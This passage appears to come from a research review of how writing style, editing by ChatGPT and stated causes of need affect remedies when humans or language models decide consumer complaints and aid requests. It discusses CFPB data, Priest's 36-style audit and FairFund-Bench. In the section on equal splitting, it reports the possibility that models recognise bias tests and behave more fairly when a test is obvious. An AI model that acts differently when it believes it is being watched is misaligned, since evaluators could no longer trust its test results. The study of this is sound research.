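"AI-written" is 1 for an AI-written complaint and 0 for a human-written one. The residual stands in for unrecorded traits that affect both the use of AI and the chance of relief, and its negative coefficient is the evidence for negative selection. The 0.339 is the estimated effect of AI after adjusting for those traits. A linear version of the model, which is easier to interpret, estimates that using AI raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 4.9 to 8.9.

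The method fails if internet access or language affects relief other than through ChatGPT use. For example, complaint handlers might treat customers from immigrant neighbourhoods differently. To check, Shin and colleagues examined 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, before ChatGPT was available. Neither instrument predicted relief in those years. This is good evidence against a long-standing link, but a new one could have appeared later. In its 2026 report, the CFPB said that credit-repair businesses and others misuse the complaint system. If such businesses began sending more complaints from certain areas after 2022, Shin and colleagues could have mistaken their influence for an effect of ChatGPT.

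The estimate is also surprisingly precise. Neighbours differ greatly in whether they use ChatGPT, so facts about a zip code only weakly predict whether a given person uses it. Instruments that weak normally produce very wide intervals. Much of the precision probably comes from the model's assumed mathematical form, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than the figure of 6.9. In their 2025 version, Shin and colleagues said the instruments suggested a potential causal link, and they relied on experiments to establish it directly.

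### The same complaints before and after editing

In three experiments, Shin and colleagues asked a total of 1,010 people in the United States to imagine that they handled complaints. Each participant read several complaints and rated how likely they would be to offer money, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). For the first two experiments, ChatGPT edited each of 20 real complaints in three ways, once for clarity, once for coherence and once for professionalism. No participant saw more than one version of the same complaint. This is a written matched-guise test in which participants rated their likelihood of making a hypothetical payment, whereas the Montreal listeners rated personality.

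| Experiment | Participants | Complaints | Rise in rating after editing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 members of the public | 20, in four versions each | 0.31 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 2 | 303 graduates with experience in finance | The same 20 | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.49) |
| 3 | 406 people with experience in finance | 50, in two versions of similar length | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.31) |

A pilot study by Shin and colleagues helps gauge the size of these effects. They showed 216 people a selection from 108 complaints that customers had written before ChatGPT was released. Half of the complaints had brought monetary relief from the firm. Participants rated these successful complaints 0.53 points higher than the others, so their judgements somewhat resembled those of real firms. Editing moved the ratings by between a third and three-fifths of that amount, which is a lot for a change of wording. But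 the participants were not spending real money and had no account records to consult. It is also unclear how many more customers would have been paid after a rise of 0.31 on a seven-point scale.

The smaller effect in the third experiment may mean that length accounted for part of the advantage in the first two, where the edited complaints were longer. Readers can take a longer complaint as a sign of effort or a stronger case. But the third experiment used different complaints and edited them only for clarity, which could also explain the smaller effect.

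It is harder to tell whether the edits changed only the delivery. ChatGPT worked from the original complaint, and Shin and colleagues compared versions of the same complaint, so the underlying dispute was the same. Another pilot study, with 490 participants, confirmed that the edits improved the presentation. It did not test whether they kept every fact intact, and Priest's checks of rewritten complaints had found some factual changes. For example, if a customer leaves it unclear whether she cancelled in March or the bank took the fee in March, the rewritten complaint might state the wrong one.

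Editing can also help the reader find facts that were already in the original. Shin and colleagues asked ChatGPT to improve clarity, coherence or professionalism, and it improved all three whichever one they asked for. Average ratings for clarity rose from 4.7 to about 5.8, and those for professionalism from 4.2 to about 5.9. So the experiments cannot show whether participants offered more because they understood the complaint better or because the writer sounded more respectable. A confused handler could ask the customer a question and still treat her fairly, but one who fully understands her and pays less because she sounds uneducated is showing the clearest form of persuasiveness bias.

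In the analysis of real complaints, changes in content are even harder to rule out. Shin and colleagues adjusted for content using a sentence embedding, which represents the meaning of each complaint as 384 numbers. This captures the subject of a complaint fairly well, but two complaints that differ only in a date or an amount can have almost the same numbers. Real customers may also ask ChatGPT which law to cite, which documents to mention and what remedy to request. The follow-up by Haendler and Heimer found that firms responded better to customers who explicitly asked for a refund and attached documents. The 6.9 points may therefore reflect both better delivery and better content. The experiments isolate delivery better, but they measure only ratings.

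### Who gains from help with writing

Shin and colleagues divided zip codes into fifths by the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, which averages about 4% in the lowest fifth and 60% in the highest. Early AI-written complaints were concentrated in the top two fifths, but by 2024 they had spread fairly evenly. The early pattern fits the explanation that users had trouble with English. It does not prove it, because the figures describe areas rather than individual users, and many people who speak Spanish or Chinese at home also write excellent English.

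Shin and colleagues conclude that AI can act as an equaliser. Their estimate of negative selection partly supports this, since it suggests that many users would otherwise have done worse than similar customers. They also say that the people who struggled most gain the most, but they do not test this with their model, which estimates one average effect for all users. The negative residual is evidence about who takes up the tool, not how much each user benefits.

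ChatGPT can also put plain writers who don't use it at a new disadvantage. Suppose three customers have identical complaints, but a fluent writer has a 47% chance of relief and two plain writers each have a 40% chance. If one of the plain writers uses ChatGPT and gains 7 points, she catches up with the fluent writer but is now 7 points ahead of the other plain writer. Internet access predicted AI use in Shin and colleagues' data, so the people left behind probably include some with poor internet access. ChatGPT's advantage may also shrink as polished complaints become normal.

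It matters whether one customer's gain comes at another's expense. A corrected credit report takes nothing from other customers, but a bank with a fixed budget for refunds might pay one person less because it paid another more. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that complaints rose by 108% between 2024 and 2025, while total monetary relief rose by only 12%, from $93.5 million to about $105 million. These figures are weak evidence that more people are competing for a fixed budget, because most complaints concern credit reporting, where firms almost never pay.

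Shin and colleagues propose that the CFPB build writing help into its complaint form, so customers would not need to find a tool themselves. They also suggest that regulators check whether firms treat complaints with similar facts alike. Writing help would improve users' chances even if handlers kept favouring polished complaints. But a customer who skipped the help and wrote one plain sentence would still be at a disadvantage unless the firm changed how it decides.

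## Bank complaints in different writing styles, decided by language models

Experiments by Shin and colleagues showed that editing a complaint with ChatGPT made human readers somewhat more willing to pay. Priest replaced the human readers with language models. He had models rewrite complaints from the same CFPB database in 36 styles each, had models choose a remedy for every version, and compared the remedies. A company might hand this kind of decision to an AI agent.

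### One complaint in 36 styles

The styles combine two ages (young and old), three places (urban, suburban and rural), two levels of education (high school and college) and three levels of socioeconomic status (low, middle and high), for 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 profiles. For each version, a language model received the original complaint and a profile, such as an old, rural, high-school-educated writer of low socioeconomic status. Its instructions were to rewrite the complaint as that person would, changing the vocabulary, sentence structure and tone but not the facts, allegations or requests. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each wrote a full set, so the results do not depend on a single model's idea of how each kind of person writes.

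The same two models then acted as deciders, each reading the set it had written. They gave every complaint a 0 for no action, a 1 for a non-monetary action such as correcting the customer's data, or a 2 for money. The third decider, Jev, read both sets. Jev is a "System One" model, a type that *SecJev* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes as returning probabilities for a given list of answers instead of writing text. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, a conference page about the company behind the model, its makers train it so that answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

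For one complaint, Jev might return 60% for no action, 30% for a non-monetary action and 10% for money. Priest turned these numbers into an expected level, here 0.30 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.50, which captures shifts too small to change the most likely answer. To get yes-or-no decisions about payment, Priest set a cut-off on the probability of money so that Jev paid exactly as often as the GPT model did on the same texts.

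With so many styles, rewriters and deciders, a researcher could easily find a striking difference by chance and report only that one. To guard against this, Priest pre-registered the study, which means recording the hypotheses and the analysis before the data exist. After exploring 2,000 complaints, Priest froze the predictions, had 1,000 new complaints rewritten into 72,000 versions, and ran the main analysis on these held-out complaints once. The pre-registration covers the direction of the style effects in Jev's output, but not the gaps in percentage points or the rates of individual instability, which Priest calculated after seeing the main results and labels as such.

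### Gaps between groups of writers

Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies. On a scale from 0 to 2, Jev's expected level for GPT-4o-mini's rewrites was 0.014 higher for old than for young styles, 0.006 higher for college than for high school and 0.008 higher for high than for low status. Priest correctly predicted nine of 12 differences. The other three all concerned Jev's most likely answer, which changes less readily than its expected level. Urban, suburban and rural styles received equally generous remedies.

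In decisions about money, the largest gap on the held-out complaints was GPT-4o-mini's 0.47-percentage-point preference for college over high-school styles (95% interval 0.08 to 0.83). When Priest added the 2,000 exploratory complaints, the largest gap was 0.84 points (0.56 to 1.11), again in GPT-4o-mini's decisions but between high and low status. The status gap was under half a point on the held-out complaints, so it must have been about a full point on the exploratory ones. The size of the bias evidently depends a good deal on which complaints are sampled.

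The 0.84-percentage-point difference is larger in relative terms because GPT-4o-mini seldom awarded money. It awarded money to low-status versions 91.7% as often as to high-status ones, which implies rates of roughly 9.3% and 10.1%. American employment regulators screen for discrimination using a "four-fifths rule", which flags groups selected less than 80% as often as the most successful group. GPT-4o-mini's 91.7% is well above that threshold, but smaller differences can still count as adverse impact under the rule, and Priest chose the rule as a benchmark after seeing the results.

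Gaps between groups are also small in larger models and other kinds of decisions. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current models applications for jobs, loans and medical attention that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In the hiring test, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, with a gap of 0.2 percentage points. However, a name carries less information than a whole message in someone's style, so these results do not rule out that models respond to writing style.

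### Different decisions on the same complaint

Priest measured individual instability as how often a decider would award money for only one of two of a complaint's 36 versions. The rate was 3.8% for GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% for GPT-5-mini and between 2.6% and 3.3% for Jev. GPT-4o-mini's decision about money varied across the 36 styles for 14.6% of complaints, and GPT-5-mini's varied for 22.9%.

These percentages include the many complaints that had no prospect of a payment in any style. For a complaint that was paid, we can also calculate the chance that it would have been refused in another style. Among pairs with different decisions, the first version is the one paid in half of cases, on average. For GPT-4o-mini, those cases make up 1.9% of all pairs. Since it grants payment to 8.6% of versions, the chance of refusal in another style is 1.9/8.6, or about 22%. The last column of the table shows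 this chance for each decider.

| Decider | Versions paid | Pairs decided differently | Chance that a paid complaint goes unpaid in another style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 22% |
| Jev, same rewrites | 8.6% | 3.3% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 28% |
| Jev, same rewrites | 11.4% | 2.6% | 11% |

Very little of this instability comes from a consistent preference for one style. Priest compared Jev's probabilities for pairs of texts by adding the sizes of the changes across the three answers and halving the total, which gives the amount of probability that moved between answers. The average was 0.021 when Jev read the same text twice and 0.058 when Priest reversed the order of the possible answers. Rewrites of a complaint by two different models were 0.091 apart when both were meant to have the same style and 0.092 apart when they were meant to have different styles,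 so asking for a different style added almost nothing to the effect of rewording the complaint.

Style effects that appeared in both models' rewrites accounted for an estimated 1.6% of the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money between versions of a complaint. The choice of rewriting model accounted for 47%, and the order of the answers and random noise together accounted for 12%. Most of the remaining 39% probably came from chance differences in wording between paraphrases, although Priest's design cannot separate these from style effects that only one of the rewriting models produced.

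Some decisions would have changed without any rewording. When Priest sent GPT-4o-mini the same texts again, it chose the same level 97.2% of the time. The other 2.8% cannot simply be subtracted from the 3.8%, because the 2.8% includes changes between no action and a non-monetary action.

Jev's probabilities change gradually with the wording, but somebody still has to turn them into payments, so rewording a complaint close to the cut-off can still change the decision. On the same rewrites, Jev's decisions differed in 3.3% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini's in 3.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Averaging Jev's probabilities over all six orders of the answers reduced its figure only to 3.2%.

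Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this problem for the same reason they can miss gaps between groups. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that language models often answer a question correctly but get a reworded version wrong, and often do the reverse. These changes cancel out in a total score.

### What the rates mean for 100,000 complaints

A bank that let GPT-4o-mini decide 100,000 complaints a year would make about 840 fewer payments if all its customers wrote in a low-status style than if they all wrote in a high-status one, based on the pooled gap of 0.84 percentage points. If half the customers wrote in each style, the 50,000 low-status writers would receive about 420 fewer payments than if they had written in the high-status style.

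If every customer had instead written in another of the 36 styles, chosen at random, about 3,800 decisions about money would have changed. About 1,900 customers would have lost a payment, and a similar number would have gained one. With GPT-5-mini, 6,300 decisions would have changed.

The 840 is a net figure, while the 3,800 counts changes in both directions. Priest warns that their ratio does not show whether the gap or the instability does more harm, and the gap is more likely to hurt the same people repeatedly.

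If each complaint has one correct outcome, then one decision must be wrong in each of the 3,800 cases where two versions with the same facts received different decisions. GPT-4o-mini must therefore get at least 1,900 of the 100,000 complaints wrong, averaged across the two versions, though nobody knows which. Someone who thinks a borderline complaint could reasonably go either way would call these decisions arbitrary rather than wrong. "Arbitrary" fits hardship exceptions better, because discretion usually leaves more than one acceptable answer.

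### How much facts and delivery matter

A model that barely read the complaints would also show small gaps between styles. To rule this out, Priest changed the facts in 200 complaints. One edit added a documented mistake by the bank that had cost the customer a specific sum, and the other made the problem the customer's own fault or a result of terms she had agreed to. GPT-4o-mini paid the strengthened complaints 91.5 percentage points more often than the weakened ones. Measured in levels of remedy, the difference between the two edits was 49 times GPT-4o-mini's largest style gap, 75 times Jev's and 387 times GPT-5-mini's. The last ratio is so high mainly because GPT-5-mini's largest style gap was only about 0.003 of a level.

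These ratios show that the models responded to the facts, but they may understate how much style matters in a close case. The two edits make a complaint either almost unanswerable or almost hopeless, and few pairs of real customers differ by that much. A third edit, which multiplied every dollar amount by ten, is a more ordinary comparison. It made the GPT models 6 to 12 points more likely to pay. The 0.84-point difference between high and low status is roughly a tenth of that, which is small but not negligible for a difference in wording.

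Priest also tried to trace GPT-4o-mini's preference for college-educated and high-status styles to particular features of the writing. Jev scored every version on 19 attributes, among them vocabulary, politeness, chronological order and the evidence mentioned, and a program added measures such as average sentence length. Priest then used a method devised by the economist Jonah Gelbach, in which each attribute contributes

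(difference in the attribute between the two styles) × (change in remedy associated with the attribute)

with the other attributes held constant in the second term. If college versions scored 0.4 higher on vocabulary, and each point of vocabulary went with a remedy 0.02 levels higher, vocabulary would contribute 0.008. The table adds up these contributions for delivery, structure and content.

| GPT-4o-mini's gap, in levels | Total | Delivery | Structure | Content |
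|---|---|---|---|---|
| College over high school | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| High over low status | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

Delivery outweighs content seven to one in the education gap and four to one in the status gap. Priest cautions that this association does not identify causes. The attributes overlap, since a writer with a large vocabulary usually has good grammar too, and one of the deciding models also scored the attributes.

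The ratio also depends on the design. The rewriting models were told to leave the content alone, so content differed little between styles and could explain little. The edited complaints show that GPT-4o-mini does not weigh delivery four to seven times as heavily as facts. The contribution of structure deserves more attention than the ratio suggests, because an agent could reduce the advantage of an orderly account by asking a muddled writer when each thing happened.

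Another result supports the idea that the models respond to signs of education. GPT-4o-mini's education gap was 0.053 levels among versions whose intended education Jev could recognise, but only 0.009 among those where Jev was unsure. Yet when GPT-4o-mini was asked to guess who had written the complaints, it labelled 92% of the versions "college" and 96% "young", so an auditor relying on those guesses would have concluded that the model could hardly tell the writers apart.

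### Rewriting every complaint in one style

If the gaps come from how complaints are written, a company could try to remove them with style standardisation. A language model rewrites each incoming complaint in one plain style, and the decider sees only the rewritten text. Priest tested this on all 36 versions of 500 held-out complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote them in calm, polite, correct English with events in chronological order, with instructions to keep every fact and not make any claim sound more or less certain.

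| Gap, in levels | As written | Standardised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, college over high school | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini, high over low status | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Jev, old over young | 0.015 | −0.012 |
| Jev, college over high school | 0.008 | −0.007 |

GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps shrank by 94% and 87%, and it remained almost as sensitive to the edited facts as before. The gaps in actual payments shrank less, from 0.63 to 0.14 points for education and from 0.80 to 0.42 for status. The sample was too small to show whether either remaining payment gap was real.

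Standardisation reversed two of Jev's gaps, so that it favoured young and high-school styles by nearly as much as it had favoured old and college ones. The reason is unclear, but the standardised texts still carried traces of the original writers. Style explained 32% of the variation in vocabulary between versions of a complaint, down from 72% before standardisation. A company that adopted the technique because it worked for GPT-4o-mini could create a new bias in a different model.

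Standardising the complaints hardly made individual decisions more stable. The average difference in remedy between two versions of a complaint went from 0.147 to 0.138 levels for GPT-4o-mini, which is within the margin of error, and from 0.084 to 0.085 for Jev. When two versions of a complaint are worded differently, their standardised versions are too, so the deciding model still receives one of many possible paraphrases. Priest also tried putting each complaint into three standard styles and taking a majority vote, which requires three times the work. The share of pairs with different decisions about money fell only slightly, from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev.

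GPT-4o-mini decided the original versions on 19 October 2026 and the standardised ones two days later, so an unannounced update in between could have looked like an effect of standardisation. To check, Priest had 100 of the complaints decided again in both forms on a single day. Neither gap shrank by a statistically significant amount, and the result did not meet the criterion Priest had set in advance. The earlier decisions on the same 100 complaints were just as inconclusive, so the reason is probably the smaller sample rather than a change in the model. Even so, the evidence that standardisation helps GPT-4o-mini comes from one run on 500 complaints, whereas Jev's reversals appeared again in the rerun.

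Standardising hardship claims could also remove useful information. The rewritten complaints were noticeably less emotional, and distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable, which some regulators expect firms to recognise. Priest recommends using the standardised text only for the automated decision and keeping the original for the record and for any human reviewer. Rewriting also cannot supply facts that a claimant has left out. If a one-sentence request for a waiver omits the customer's history of punctual payments, the rewritten version would be slightly more polished but would still omit it.

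### From bank errors to hardship exceptions

Priest's instructions to the deciders were very different from those of an agent with authority to waive a fee. Priest asked them whether the bank had made an error and told them that no action was needed if none was evident. The examples of complaints that deserve nothing included disputes about clearly disclosed fees. A model that followed these instructions would refuse to waive a late fee for someone who had lost her job, however well she put her case. The audit therefore tests how style affects the search for a mistake, and only indirectly how it affects leniency.

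The instructions also stated that 66% of complaints require no action, 31% a non-monetary correction and 3% money. These figures encourage a model to refuse, and frequent refusal limits how often style can change the decision. If a model pays a share r of all versions, its decisions can differ in at most about 2r(1 − r) of pairs of versions of the same complaint. This limit is 16% for a model that pays 8.6% and 50% for one that pays half. An agent that grants about half of its hardship requests could therefore change its decisions with style much more often than GPT-4o-mini did, and could show wider gaps between groups, but whether it would is unknown.

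The changes of fact detected in the rewrites explain little of the instability in decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged such changes in 3.3% of a sample and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, but only 1.8% were flagged by both. When Priest excluded the flagged versions of the 40 complaints checked this way, GPT-4o-mini still decided 4.7% of pairs differently, compared with 5.0% when all versions were included. Both checking models may have missed some changes.

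GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini are small models, and a company might use a stronger one. Other tests suggest that this would help somewhat:

- In Basu and Chakraborty (2026), *When Names Change Verdicts*, 11 models decided pairs of scenarios that differed in a name, a credential or the way a fact was framed. The decision changed in 1.3% of pairs for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.7% for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Trivial edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym, changed about 5% of decisions on their own, so many of the models were no more sensitive to the tested features than to noise.
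- Three leading models made medical choices in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026). Rewording a case changed fewer than 9% of their decisions on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that changed when they saw the same text again.
- Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, had 18 models grade call-centre workers from transcripts. Changes in a worker's identity, background or manner of speaking reversed between 5.4% and 13.0% of the models' yes-or-no judgements, with lower rates for larger models.

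None of these tests involved a claimant asking for an exception, and in the call-centre study the speaker being judged was the employee. In Priest's audit, the newer GPT-5-mini was less stable than GPT-4o-mini, although it was tested on a different set of rewrites. A newer model therefore does not guarantee steadier decisions.

The models in the audit made every decision after a single message, so the results don't show whether follow-up questions would help plain writers catch up or give fluent writers more chances to argue their case.

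The main gap is that Priest varied who seemed to be writing but not how hard they were trying to persuade. Jev scored the complaints for emotion, confidence and entitlement, but the rewriting models had no instructions to make any version pleading, matter-of-fact, insistent or apologetic. None of the 36 profiles described someone in hardship. Typical high-school and college prose may differ much less than a bare request and an account written to move the reader, so the half-point gaps could understate what a deliberately persuasive claimant would gain.

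## Requests for aid that give different reasons for the need

Priest kept the facts of each bank complaint the same and changed the style, which had a small effect on average. One fact that people weigh is whether the claimant caused the need, so a clerk might waive a late fee for someone who was laid off but not for someone who gambled away his wages. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether language models draw the same distinction by giving 14 models requests for help with medical bills, rent or education costs. When the models compared requests side by side, the stated reason for the need affected how they allocated money much more than the race or gender suggested by the claimant's name did.

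### How people judge who deserves help

Wim van Oorschot and Femke Roosma, who study public attitudes to welfare, drew on surveys from Western countries to identify five criteria by which people judge claimants. The initials spell CARIN:

- control, or whether the claimants caused their own need;
- attitude, or whether they are grateful;
- reciprocity, or whether they have contributed something or helped others;
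- identity, or whether they belong to the same group as the person judging;
- need, or how severe the hardship is.

Lukk mainly tests control. The claimants' names signal race and gender, which fall under identity, and the three types of expense vary the need. Every request ends with thanks, which holds attitude constant. Reciprocity plays little part.

### One rent request in five versions

Lukk wrote the requests by hand so that a language model's habits would not influence a test of language models. To keep them realistic, Lukk compared them with 1,291,163 American campaigns on GoFundMe, a website where people ask the public for money. Lukk used the campaigns to help choose the situations, the length of the requests and the closing thanks, which appear in more than half of real campaigns.

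In one rent request, the claimant says that she relied on her car to get to work and to the shops. Without it, she has had to give up most of her shifts. She is two months behind on her rent and fears eviction. Only the explanation for the missing car changes:

| Version | What happened to the car |
|---|---|
| No cause | She does not say. |
| External cause | She had an accident and cannot afford the repair. |
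| Self-caused | She kept putting off a check on the engine, and the car broke down. |
| Stigmatised cause | She got a drink-driving charge, had an accident and cannot afford the repair. |
| Stigmatised cause with recovery | The same happened, but she takes responsibility and has started counselling about alcohol. |

Lukk wrote five versions of each of 15 such situations, then varied the claimants' names to signal four racial groups and two genders, producing 15 × 5 × 8 = 600 requests. The models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked small sets of them, and divided $10,000 among the claimants in each set. They had to answer only in numbers, and Lukk turned off or limited their step-by-step reasoning wherever possible.

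### What each reason was worth

Some sets made the comparison obvious, for example by using four requests that were identical except for the names. In the disguised sets, each claimant also had a different situation, so no single prompt looked like a test of racial bias. Lukk rotated the names and situations so that each group appeared equally often in each situation. The sets differed in size, so the last column of the table gives each difference as a percentage of an equal share of the $10,000.

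| Comparison | Difference in dollars (95% interval) | Claimants in the set | Percentage of an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| External over self-caused need | 469 (336 to 603) | 5 | 23% |
| Self-caused over stigmatised need | 691 (543 to 840) | 5 | 35% |
| Stigmatised need with recovery over without | 795 (355 to 1,234) | 5 | 40% |
| Between racial groups, disguised | 121 | 4 | 5% |
| Between genders, disguised | 102 | 2 | 2% |
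| Between racial groups, obvious | 36 | 4 | 1% |
| Between genders, obvious | 25 | 2 | 0.5% |

Grok 4.20 raises the average for recovery. It gave claimants who mentioned recovery $3,508 more than those who did not, while the other 13 models gave them about $590 more on average.

The first three rows also come from obvious sets, where five versions of one story appeared together and differed only in the cause. Disguised sets produced smaller gaps. On a subset of these, the median model gave requests with external causes only $165 more than those with self-caused ones and paid $100 for recovery. Both figures are much closer to the $121 gap between racial groups. The comparison is rough because it sets medians against averages, but it suggests that a model gives less weight to the cause when the requests also differ in other ways.

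The models agreed more about causes of need than about race. When dividing money, every model favoured people whose need had an external cause over those who had caused their own, self-caused need over stigmatised need, and people in recovery over those who were not. The racial and gender gaps average the size of each model's difference, ignoring which group it favoured, so opposite preferences add to the gaps instead of cancelling out. Chance variation also adds to them.

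The amounts also depended on the instructions. Lukk originally asked the models to divide the money by "funding priority". Adding that this meant who would benefit most raised the $165 to $280 and the $100 for recovery to $433. Adding that it meant who most deserved support raised them to $381 and $467. A company that tells its agent to help "deserving" customers may therefore get harsher judgements of fault than it intended.

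The ratings most closely resemble the work of a service agent, which usually sees one claim at a time. A statement of recovery raised the rating by 0.21 to 0.31 points on the five-point scale, while a name that suggested a Black rather than a white claimant raised it by 0.09 points. Lukk did not ask for yes-or-no decisions, so it is unknown whether 0.3 points would turn a refusal into a waiver.

Larger models generally followed the human pattern more closely. To compare rankings with dollars, Lukk converted each gap into a standardised difference,

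d = (average for one version − average for the other) / standard deviation

and averaged four such differences in causes for each model. The result was 1.33 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.30 for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much smaller model. A company that switches to a stronger model may therefore find that the stated cause counts for more.

### Why the models split the money equally

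In the obvious sets, where the requests differed only in names, the median model gave every claimant the same amount 100% of the time, both when race varied and when gender did. Grok 4.20 was the main exception and split the money equally in about a third of the obvious sets that varied race. In the disguised sets, the median model split the money equally in 2% of race comparisons and 28% of gender comparisons.

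Some models even ranked claimants equally, although the task required a different rank for each. They gave tied ranks in 6.8% of the obvious race sets but only 0.06% of the disguised sets.

Lukk offers three explanations. Models may detect a bias test and give the answer that looks best. They may instead have learned this response from similar bias tests in their training data, without identifying the prompt as a test. Or the answer may simply be correct, since two people with identical requests should get identical amounts.

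The last explanation accounts for most of the change in equal splitting, because a fair judge has reasons to divide the money unequally once the requests describe different situations. That judge should still not favour one racial group on average. Lukk points out that the racial gaps were three to four times larger in the disguised sets. This is some evidence that the models behave better when a test is obvious, although chance variation could account for part of the increase.

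When requests differed only in the cause of the need, the models almost never split the money equally (the median rate was 3%). They were therefore not splitting money equally whenever requests looked alike. They may still have detected that they were being tested, because a model could recognise a fairness test and still treat fault as relevant. Lukk suggests that separating the explanations would require a model whose training is public.

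Auditors testing an agent for persuasiveness bias should put the plain and moving versions of a request in separate prompts, since an agent that sees both together may treat them alike only because the comparison is obvious. The type of task can also affect the results. The models in Lukk's study slightly favoured Asian over white claimants when they rated requests individually, but ranked Asian claimants slightly lower when they compared requests side by side.

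### Causes that an agent cannot check

The five versions state different facts, so these results do not test the effect of delivery. The recovery version is a partial exception because it includes both an expression of remorse ("I take responsibility") and a fact (the counselling). Lukk's design cannot show which of the two the models favoured.

An agent can seldom check the cause of a crash or a claim about counselling. In the drink-driving version of the rent request, the claimant says she got a drink-driving charge and had an accident. In the external version, she mentions only the accident. A drunk driver could write the external version without lying, just by leaving out the charge. Averaged over all 15 situations, the external version received $1,160 more than the stigmatised one, or 58% of an equal share, so a claimant who discloses the charge gets less for doing so.

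By contrast, claimants gain by mentioning recovery. Someone who has started counselling may not think to mention it, and others can claim it falsely. An agent that rewards the statement will favour people who know that it helps.

Lukk did not test who knows which causes to mention. The better-off bank customers in Haendler and Heimer's data, who more often asked outright for a refund, may also know this better. But keeping quiet about a drink-driving charge takes little education, and some people from every background will do it.

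### Tests with patients and homeless households

Models do not always penalise people for causing their own need. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. They tested some of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Patient A had no harmful habits, while Patient B used to drink heavily, use drugs or smoke. In earlier research with the same scenarios, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to Patient A. The models did so in 9.4% of answers with reasoning and 24.7% without, and mostly chose to decide at random.

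The models still considered Patient B responsible for the behaviour. In a related set of scenarios, they rated the patient's responsibility at 4.43 out of 5, almost the same as people's 4.42. But they considered it unfair to decide on that basis, rating the unfairness at an average of 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people.

Differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. Patient B had always stopped the harmful behaviour, which makes him most like the recovering claimants in Lukk's test. Lukk also limited the models' reasoning, and the kidney results suggest that reasoning makes models less willing to act on blame. The option to decide at random is a less likely explanation, because the models in Lukk's study could have split the money equally and almost never did when the causes differed.

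An earlier study, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), found a different pattern again, with models generally favouring lighter drinkers and rarely choosing to flip a coin. Many models gave drinking more weight than age, whereas people did the reverse. When Hosseini and colleagues repeated the question from their later study with a coin flip as the random option, models still preferred chance. They attribute the difference to the later study's scenario, in which the patients were otherwise identical and the behaviour made no medical difference to the choice. Models may therefore penalise past behaviour mainly when it seems to predict a worse result. If so, an agent might overlook fault when it waives a single fee but count it when it agrees to a payment plan, which depends on what the customer does next, though nobody has tested this.

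Ignorance of the risks also worked as a stronger excuse with the models than with people, whose choices changed little. Models without reasoning gave the kidney to Patient A in 37.4% of answers when Patient B had known the risks, but in 12.6% when he had no access to the information. In a dispute about a fee, "nobody told me" might work better on an AI agent than on a clerk, and the agent often couldn't check that claim either.

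Both kidney studies used short, invented cases. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used real questionnaires from households seeking homelessness services in St. Louis. To keep the data private, they ran two small models on their own computers. Each model compared about 40% of the possible pairs of households, and a program combined that model's choices into a ranking. They then repeated the whole procedure.

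The two rankings from the same model often differed widely. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, their agreement ranged from 0.13 to 0.25 for a Llama model and from 0.03 to 0.48 for a DeepSeek model. Some of the disagreement probably arose because each run compared different pairs. The rankings were also almost unrelated to the official vulnerability scores, but those scores have been criticized too, so this does not prove that the models were wrong. For families and young people, unanswered questions affected a household's rank, which could disadvantage plain-spoken claimants who leave things out.

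Pokharel and colleagues also gave larger models ten pairs of households whose details were already public. These models usually gave the same answer each time they saw the same pair, but they sometimes favoured the household at greater risk of returning to homelessness and sometimes the one at lower risk, much as ordinary people had in an earlier experiment.

Comparing claims in pairs can also produce contradictions. A model may put household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, which leaves no sensible order for the three. In a follow-up, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Rank?*, the researchers measured this with

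ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples) / (largest possible number)

where ζ (zeta) is 1 if there are no contradictions. Five claims can contain at most five circular triples, so a model that produced two would score 0.6. The follow-up tested three small models on the homelessness data and on emergency-room patients. The Llama model contradicted itself least within a run, but the Qwen model gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next. A company could therefore pick a model that seems consistent on one measure and still give a claimant a different place in the queue on another day. Pokharel and colleagues regard such arbitrary treatment as unfair in itself, even when every group does equally well on average. They also note that their measures cannot detect a model that is consistently biased.

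Need is only one basis for allocating help. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), 20 models distributed tasks in a simulated community. Most favoured total output even though this produced severe inequality, and appeals to social influence easily changed their allocations. Nobody in the simulation pleaded hardship, but the result is another reason not to assume that models have a settled view of whom to prioritise.

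### Whether models should follow human judgements of deservingness

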